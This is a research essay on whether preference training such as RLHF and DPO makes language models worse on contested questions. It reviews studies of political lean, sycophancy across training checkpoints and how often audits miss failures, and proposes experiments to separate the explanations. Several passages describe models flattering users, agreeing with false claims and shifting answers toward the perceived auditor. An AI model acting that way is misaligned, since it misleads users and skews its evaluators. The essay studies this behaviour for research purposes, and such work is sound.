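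Grok and Mistral behaved much like this. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. General caution explains the other six models' results less well, because they didn't vote no significantly more than half the time. The contrast between principles and concrete proposals is also less clear than it sounds, because one Smartvote question is about a specific policy, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

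He rejects the explanation that the referenda supplied more balanced information, because the questionnaire included arguments for and against each proposal and the short referendum summaries did not. His remaining explanation is the answer format, since Smartvote allows four answers and a referendum only two. He argues that this difference could lower agreement overall without reversing its direction, but concedes he can't fully separate the format's effect from a real change in behavior.

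Memorization of the results could also have contributed. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9 percent of the time. A model that only reproduced memorized outcomes would agree most with whichever party won most often, possibly a centrist one. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the winning side on votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes.

He calls RLHF and DPO the leading candidates for why the models' questionnaire answers are so similar. But he tested no base models, so this explanation relies on others' research.

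Questionnaires also have flaws. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones among the 62 in the Political Compass Test, the most widely used questionnaire. A model that tends to agree with statements will therefore look more right-wing than it is. This imbalance can't explain why so many studies place models on the left, and may have hidden part of the lean. But the paper also finds that models change their answers in response to partisan cues, so a political score may partly measure sycophancy towards the person asking.

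*The Neutral Mask* (2026) gave an instruction-tuned model 84 open-ended prompts and got a neutral answer with several perspectives every time. The paper suggests that the left-wing lean in earlier studies may come from forcing models to choose. However, Phan and colleagues point out that a model can look balanced by hedging every answer until it is of little use.

### Before and after preference training

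Few studies of contested questions compare a model with its earlier version. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, studied political stereotypes by asking models where the Democratic and Republican parties stand on ten topics, such as health insurance and defense spending. Most topics used a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers compared the answers with survey data on where each party's supporters place themselves. This makes it possible to check a model's answers about what supporters believe, even though the policy questions themselves have no agreed answer.

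In a comparison they call preliminary, the researchers tested the base version of Llama 2 70B and the chat version, which had gone through RLHF. The two versions gave the same average placement in 8 of 20 cases. In several of the other cases, the chat version placed Republicans further to the right. Mainly for this reason, the researchers conclude that RLHF may lead a model to exaggerate party positions.

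The published averages give a less consistent picture. Across the ten topics, the average gap between the parties was 1.1 points among supporters, 1.6 in the base model's answers and 2.1 in the chat model's. The chat model's gap was wider than the base model's on four topics, narrower on three and the same on three. Some of the base model's averages appear to rest on only two or three usable answers. Even a clear difference between the models couldn't be attributed to preference optimization alone, because the chat model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

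Barmettler cites research in which instruction tuning moved base models from near the political center to the left. Phan and colleagues cite a study of 18 models whose preference for Biden over Trump was stronger after instruction tuning and RLHF. These results suggest that post-training as a whole contributes to the leftward lean, but they don't identify the stage responsible.

Yang and colleagues found that Tülu 3 agreed more with users on philosophy questions after DPO. Such questions are often contested, and an answer that changes to match the user's opinion meets the framing criterion, so this is a published degradation on contested questions that researchers have traced to preference optimization. The finding concerns one model, and the test recorded only which side it took, so it can't show whether the model's arguments became worse.

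### Whether these failures go unreported

Researchers do report failures on contested questions. The literature on political slant alone covers dozens of models and many countries. One researcher, David Rozado, has published results from 15 political orientation tests and 24 models.

A defender of the detection-bias view can reply that most of these studies used multiple-choice questionnaires, which a script can score. These tests record the model's choice but not whether the model left out an important objection, relied on weak evidence or sounded too certain. Published reports would then overrepresent the political failures that are easiest to measure, as the view predicts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses an agree-disagree scale because it allows direct comparison, but adds open-ended questions because models may tend to agree and because free-text answers are closer to normal use.

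This reply is weaker than it was a few years ago because researchers now have several tests of open-ended political answers, and language models make these tests easy to expand. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs of mirrored prompts in the 60 topic categories of Anthropic's test.

Open-ended tests don't always find serious slant, either. *Polistemics* (2026) tested models as sources of information about politics and elections. When given good information, the models treated German parties fairly evenly, scoring 94 to 99 percent for each. The gaps between parties grew when the information was missing, vague or contradictory. The largest gap appeared when information was missing, with Qwen scoring 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others. Most of the gaps came from how well the models expressed uncertainty and stuck to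 their sources, and open partiality contributed little. A questionnaire about the models' own opinions would have missed this problem.

Even these newer tests mostly examine finished models. No published study appears to have measured the quality of arguments on contested questions immediately before and after preference optimization. The literature covers political opinions well and the treatment of opposing sides increasingly well, but it seems to contain very little evidence on whether preference optimization makes arguments worse.

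### When a degradation may be a disagreement about values

Some changes look like degradation only to people with certain values. If a model becomes more progressive, a conservative may call it biased while a progressive sees an improvement. Aggregating preferences by majority can entrench one group's view, but people who share that view may see nothing wrong. A model's political lean may also be linked to its accuracy. Phan and colleagues cite research in which training for truthfulness produced a left-wing lean, so removing a lean could sometimes make answers less accurate.

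They define bias as inconsistency. By this definition, someone who hates all animals equally isn't biased against cats, and a model may criticize religion harshly as long as it applies the same standard to each religion. The definition works best when both prompts describe the same facts. Blaming whichever party isn't telling the story, for example, is hard to defend under any consistent set of values.

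For political topics, someone still has to decide which subjects are counterparts, and that choice can be contested. Phan and colleagues' training method also rewards answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. They acknowledge that the midpoint may not be the consensus position, and that lopsided examples would skew the model's idea of balance.

Another approach is to judge a response by whether people on opposing sides approve of it. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Stray and colleagues propose this standard for political questions and support it with a large human evaluation. This standard avoids choosing a correct position, but a vague response might win broad approval by saying little, and both sides might approve of a response with an error neither notices.

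On contested questions, factual errors are stronger evidence of degradation than a political lean or a narrower range of views, because people can reasonably disagree about which views a model should favor or leave out. People who disagree about health insurance, for example, can still agree that a model has misstated what Republicans believe, invented a source or claimed a consensus that doesn't exist.

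## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each explanation of the reported ordering leads to its own prediction about what happens when researchers change one condition and leave the others alone.

| Change | Detection bias | Optimization pressure | Data volume | Rater pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure every failure with equal statistical power | Some little-reported failures turn out as large as the familiar ones | The familiar failures are still the largest | Failures are largest in domains with few comparisons | Failures are largest where raters reward or overlook a flaw |
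| Raise KL divergence, same data | No prediction about true failures, though judges may miss more of them | The attributes that the reward model favors most change first | Domains with few comparisons go wrong first | The pool's tastes show more strongly |
| Equalize comparisons per domain | No change | No change in the order of attributes | Differences between domains shrink | Little change, since more labels don't alter tastes |
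| Replace the rater pool, keep the evaluators | No change | Same order if both pools share the main biases | No change | The order changes |

Raising the KL divergence is the least informative of these changes because failures should increase under the pressure, data-volume and rater-pool explanations alike. Pressure and data volume are especially hard to tell apart. In the earlier example based on the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, a domain with 200 comparisons could support a divergence of only 5.3, not 8. Lowering the divergence or collecting about 15 times as many comparisons would fix this, so "too much pressure" and "too little data" describe the same problem.

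The explanations can all be partly true because they concern different terms of the reporting formula. Pressure, data and raters affect how often failures occur, while detection bias affects whether anyone notices them. A failure might begin with too few comparisons, grow under pressure, and go unreported because judges miss it. Experiments need to vary these factors together to measure how much each contributes.

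### A factorial design

A factorial experiment tests every combination of its conditions, so two levels each of pressure, data volume and rater pool give eight combinations. Every run counts towards all three comparisons, since half the runs have high pressure, half have evenly spread data and half use each type of rater.

The starting model should have supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Its fine-tuning data should be human-written, because answers copied from a preference-trained model could introduce the side effects before preference training begins. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends at least two starting models. Using two would double the cost given below.

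Each run could use 12,000 comparisons from coding, medicine and contested questions. In the even condition, each domain gets 4,000. In the uneven condition, contested questions get 200 and the other two get 5,900 each. The total stays fixed, so an effect on contested questions can't come from the overall amount of data. Both conditions should use the same 200 contested prompts, with twenty pairs of answers per prompt in the even condition and one in the uneven condition. Otherwise the number of comparisons and the range of subjects would change together, as they did in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues.

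The two rater pools, perhaps specialists and crowdworkers, should judge the same pairs. Each pool should include several separately recruited groups, say six, because a difference between just two groups might come from a few individuals. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalyzed a rating dataset called POPQUORN and found that every significant effect in the original analysis disappeared once the model accounted for each rater's habits. Some pairs should appear twice so researchers can check whether the pools are equally consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters could by itself reverse many majority verdicts.

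Each group labels 15,800 pairs, enough for both data conditions (5,900 + 5,900 + 4,000). The twelve groups together produce 189,600 judgments, about three times as many as OpenAI released with its 2020 summarization work. Each group's labels are used to train two reward models, and each reward model is used to train one language model at low pressure and one at high pressure, for 48 runs in total.

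Divergences of 4 and 8 are reasonable first guesses for the two pressure levels. By the same law, the limit for 4,000 comparisons is a divergence of 8.3, so only high pressure with 200 comparisons exceeds its limit. A pilot would have to adjust these values, because reinforcement learning needs a larger divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result.

Before training starts, the researchers should publish the list of failures they will measure and the change they will count as a degradation. They also need a common unit, such as the standard deviation of each attribute among the starting model's answers. A rise in serious errors from 20 to 25 percent is then 0.125 standard deviations. Detecting a length change of that size takes about 1,000 answers per model, compared with the 5,390 calculated earlier for errors with imperfect judges. Equal power therefore requires collecting about five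 times as many answers for errors as for length. A common unit doesn't make the changes equally harmful, though, and readers may reasonably care more about the errors.

The people who judge the finished models should come from neither rater pool and see answers in random order, without knowing which condition produced them. Hiding the condition completely is impossible, because a judge may guess that a long, confident answer came from a heavily optimized model. The negative control described earlier would reveal some of the judges' biases.

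### How many runs and judgments

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives different scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report. The number of runs each condition needs is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, calculates from its own measurements that detecting a five-point difference takes 16 runs per condition and a two-point difference about 100. With the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power, those figures imply a σ of about 5 points.

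In the tests by Yang and colleagues where preference training raised sycophancy, the average rise was 4.2 points. Detecting a rise of that size takes 23 runs per condition. A factorial design with 48 runs has 24 at each level of each factor, which is just enough. Detecting whether one factor changes another's effect is harder. For example, 48 runs can show whether pressure does more harm when data are scarce only if its effects with scarce and plentiful data differ by at least about 8 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 128 runs.

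Judging open answers adds more noise. Detecting a five-point difference in serious errors with the imperfect judges from the earlier example takes about 680 judged answers per run, or nearly 33,000 in all. At ten minutes each, judging them would take one expert about 5,400 hours, or roughly three years of work. The rater comparison also has less statistical power than you would expect from the number of runs, because it rests on twelve groups of people.

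The published experiment closest in scale may be *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026). It crossed model size, data budget, the split between supervised and preference training, task, algorithm and model family, but did not vary the rater pool. Repeating every combination with several seeds would have cost too much, so the study repeated only a subset, using three seeds, and the main trends held there.

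### Reading two possible results

Suppose the finished experiment gives one of two sets of invented results, in percentage points. Effects smaller than about three points could be chance.

| | Result A: agrees with false claims | Result A: omits the main counterargument | Result B: agrees with false claims | Result B: omits the main counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise over the starting model | 9 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
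| Effect of higher pressure | +8 | +1 | +4 | +5 |
| Effect of even data | 0 | −1 | 0 | −8 |
| Effect of changing the rater pool | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The pressure explanation would be favored by Result A, in which agreement with false claims rises most and depends on pressure, while omitted counterarguments barely rise even though the study had a good chance of detecting a real increase. Few papers would then report omitted counterarguments because there was little to find. The near-zero rater effect would apply only to the two kinds of rater pool tested.

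In Result B, the less familiar failure is larger, so its absence from the literature would be evidence of detection bias. Data volume also matters, since evening out the comparisons removes eight points of the harm. The average rise is still seven points after that, so scarcity can't be the whole cause.

The five-point pressure effect in Result B could also be misleading because it is an average. Higher pressure might add nine points when contested questions have 200 comparisons and only one point when they have 4,000. A developer who read only the average would reduce pressure everywhere, even though collecting more comparisons on contested questions would have removed most of the effect.

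### Correcting counts with planted failures

Estimating how much an existing audit misses takes less work. Researchers plant failures of a known kind among the answers and see how many the auditors find. If the auditors find 10 of 40 planted failures, their detection rate is 25 percent. If they also find 30 unplanted failures, the estimated total of unplanted failures is 30 / 0.25 = 120.

The correction also has to allow for false alarms. Rearranging the earlier formula for the recorded error rate m gives the true rate,

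e = (m − f) / (c − f)

where c is again the share of errors caught and f the share of sound answers wrongly flagged. Lee and colleagues give the equivalent formula for accuracy.

The correction works worst when detection is poor, which is when researchers need it most. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the correction becomes unstable as its denominator, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, shrinks. If judges catch 30 percent of errors and wrongly flag 20 percent of sound answers, a recorded rate of 22 percent implies a true rate of 20 percent, and a recorded rate of 24 percent implies a true rate of 40 percent.

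*Catching One in Five* (2026) illustrates the problem with an automated judge that checks AI agents handling transactions and finds only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge flags 10 percent of cases, the true rate could be from 29 to 56 percent. The paper presents this range as a rough illustration because it measured detection by kind of defect, while the formula behind the range requires detection by conversational turn. On one dataset, the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can correct a rate of zero. If ten defects were present and the judge had a 20 percent chance of catching each, it would miss them all 11 percent of the time.

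In the factorial experiment, researchers would need to plant failures separately in each condition, because training can make errors more convincing. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) made this kind of correction separately for each condition, using 48 checked examples in each, and concluded that 48 were too few for a precise result. If half of the 48 contained a failure and the judges caught 17 of those 24, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 85 percent.

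Experiments that plant failures can mislabel them. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) inserted rule violations into valid records of financial agents' actions. An older version of its answer key listed only one violation for some records that contained two, so auditors lost marks for correct findings. After the correction, auditors reported exactly one of two planted violations in 62 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the auditor and domain, and both in at most 33 percent. A detection rate measured on answers with one planted failure may therefore overestimate detection in answers with several.

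Planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones, as the AuditBench results suggested. And the method can't correct for kinds of failure nobody thought to plant.

### Estimating the total from two audits

Capture-recapture works without a list of known failures. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and check what share of a later catch has marks. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed.

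For failures in a language model, two teams audit the same model separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ failures and m of these are the same, then

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If the second team finds 60 percent of what the first team found, it has probably found about 60 percent of everything. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used a version of this estimate with a small-sample correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. Two automatic searches flagged 49 and 56 prediction markets of a certain kind, with 30 in common, which gives an estimated total of 91, with a 95 percent interval from 78 to 104. According to the paper, the estimate is too low if the searches tend to miss the same markets.

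That problem would be severe here. Suppose a model has 24 easy failures and 40 hard ones, and an audit has an 80 percent chance of finding each easy failure and a 5 percent chance of finding each hard one. On average, two independent teams would find the following:

| | True number | Found by each audit | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 24 | 19.2 | 15.36 |
| Hard failures | 40 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
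| Total | 64 | 21.2 | 15.46 |

The formula gives 21.2² / 15.46, or about 29, but the true total is 64. Together the teams have already found about 27 different failures, so they would conclude that only two remain when there are 37. The easy failures make the overlap large, which wrongly suggests that the teams have found nearly everything.

When two audits share the same detection probabilities, the estimate is roughly the true total divided by 1 + v², where v is the standard deviation of those probabilities divided by their average. Here v² is about 1.2, so the estimate is less than half the true number. The method underestimates more when detection varies more between kinds of failure, and according to the detection-bias view, this variation is large.

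Estimating each group separately would work in principle. If each team finds two hard failures and they share 0.1 on average, the formula gives the correct total, 2² / 0.1 = 40. In practice, the two teams would have no hard failure in common about nine times in ten, and the formula would then divide by zero. The small-sample version avoids this, but when each team finds two hard failures and none match, it gives an estimate of 8 instead of 40.

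Results from software engineering fit this arithmetic. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, reports that real inspections break the method's assumptions in ways that lead to underestimates, and proposes a correction based on past experience. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* compared several versions of the method on data from real inspections and found none accurate enough when there were too few inspectors.

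Teams that share no methods or staff can still miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later theory explained this by the difficulty of the inputs, because hard cases defeat everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander express the effect of correlated misses as an effective number of auditors,

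n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two auditors' misses. In the example above, ρ is about 0.6, so two audits are worth 1.25 independent ones and no number of similar audits is worth more than 1.7.

Using language models as auditors doesn't avoid the problem, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that its nine model judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation between errors was 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in training seed and averaged 0.24 for different models, so mixing models helps somewhat.

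The estimate becomes accurate if one of the audits finds every kind of failure equally often. Suppose the second team has a 30 percent chance of finding any failure, easy or hard. On average, it then finds 19.2 failures and shares 6.36 with the first team, so the estimate is 21.2 × 19.2 / 6.36 = 64, which is the true total. An audit could approximate this by drawing a random 30 percent of answers and having specialists check each one completely, provided each failure belongs to a single answer. That costs far more than a second ordinary audit. Choosing a second team with the opposite strengths can make the estimate much too high. A team that found 80 percent of the hard failures and 5 percent of the easy ones would raise it to about 275.

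Even a correct count of the failures wouldn't measure how much they matter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) notes that capture-recapture counts defects, whereas the chance that a user encounters one depends on how people use the software. Forty hidden failures on questions nobody asks might do less harm than one failure on a question about medical dosage.

### Testing archived checkpoints

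Researchers can also check the detection-bias view by applying a new test to old models, as proposed earlier. If preference optimization caused the failure, the failure rate should jump at the preference stage even in models trained before anyone reported the problem. This needs no new training runs, and several teams did part of it for sycophancy in 2026.

In the largest study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints, most of them from pretraining, across 30 lines of open models. For each of 240 short moral accounts, they wrote the assistant's first verdict, had the user either object or make a neutral remark, and measured how much more often the verdict changed after an objection. In most lines, models already gave way to objections before any post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by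 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage and by 59 points 2,000 steps later, after instruction data had entered the training mix. Between base model and release, the effect typically changed by 11 points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from 13 checkpoints. Every base model gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. But base models largely kept their answers when a user merely objected, and every post-trained model gave up its answer more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty.

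Yao and colleagues explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies by separating how strongly a model prefers its answer from how much a user's claim shifts that preference. For example, if a base model prefers its answer by 2 units of log-odds and a user's claim shifts the log-odds by 2.5 against it, the answer changes. If post-training raises the preference to 4 and the shift to 3, the answer stays the same, and a test that counts changed answers records less sycophancy even though the claim has more influence. The stage of training at which a failure seems to begin can therefore depend on the test. Huang and Cai supplied the model's first answer, while Yao and colleagues let the model choose its own, which may be one reason they disagree about base models.

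Huang and Cai also recorded which questions each released model gave way on most, and tested how well earlier checkpoints predicted this after accounting for the models' behavior without pressure. Base models predicted little. On the direct-answering line of OLMo 3 7B, using the SFT checkpoint removed 53 percent of the remaining prediction error, and using the DPO checkpoint removed 92 percent. Preference optimization can thus change which questions a model fails on while its average score hardly moves, in which case comparing averages before and after would show no degradation. A fixed set of test questions chosen because an older model failed on them could miss the new failures.

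Commercial models rarely come with intermediate checkpoints, so a rougher version of the test compares them by release date. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured whether a model raised more arguments for the side a user already leaned towards. They sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. Public attention to sycophancy rose sharply in 2025, so the lack of a clear trend is consistent with reports following attention more closely than incidence. It is also consistent with stronger optimization and better corrections cancelling out, and the comparison can't separate the effects of preference optimization from those of the rest of training.

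All of these studies looked for a failure that researchers had reported by 2022. A more decisive experiment would test for something the literature has barely measured, such as omitted counterarguments on contested questions, in the same public checkpoints immediately before and after preference optimization. One pair of checkpoints wouldn't be enough, because a different random seed might have moved the result by several points. Huang and Cai collected 30 model lines, so there are probably enough open models to try it.
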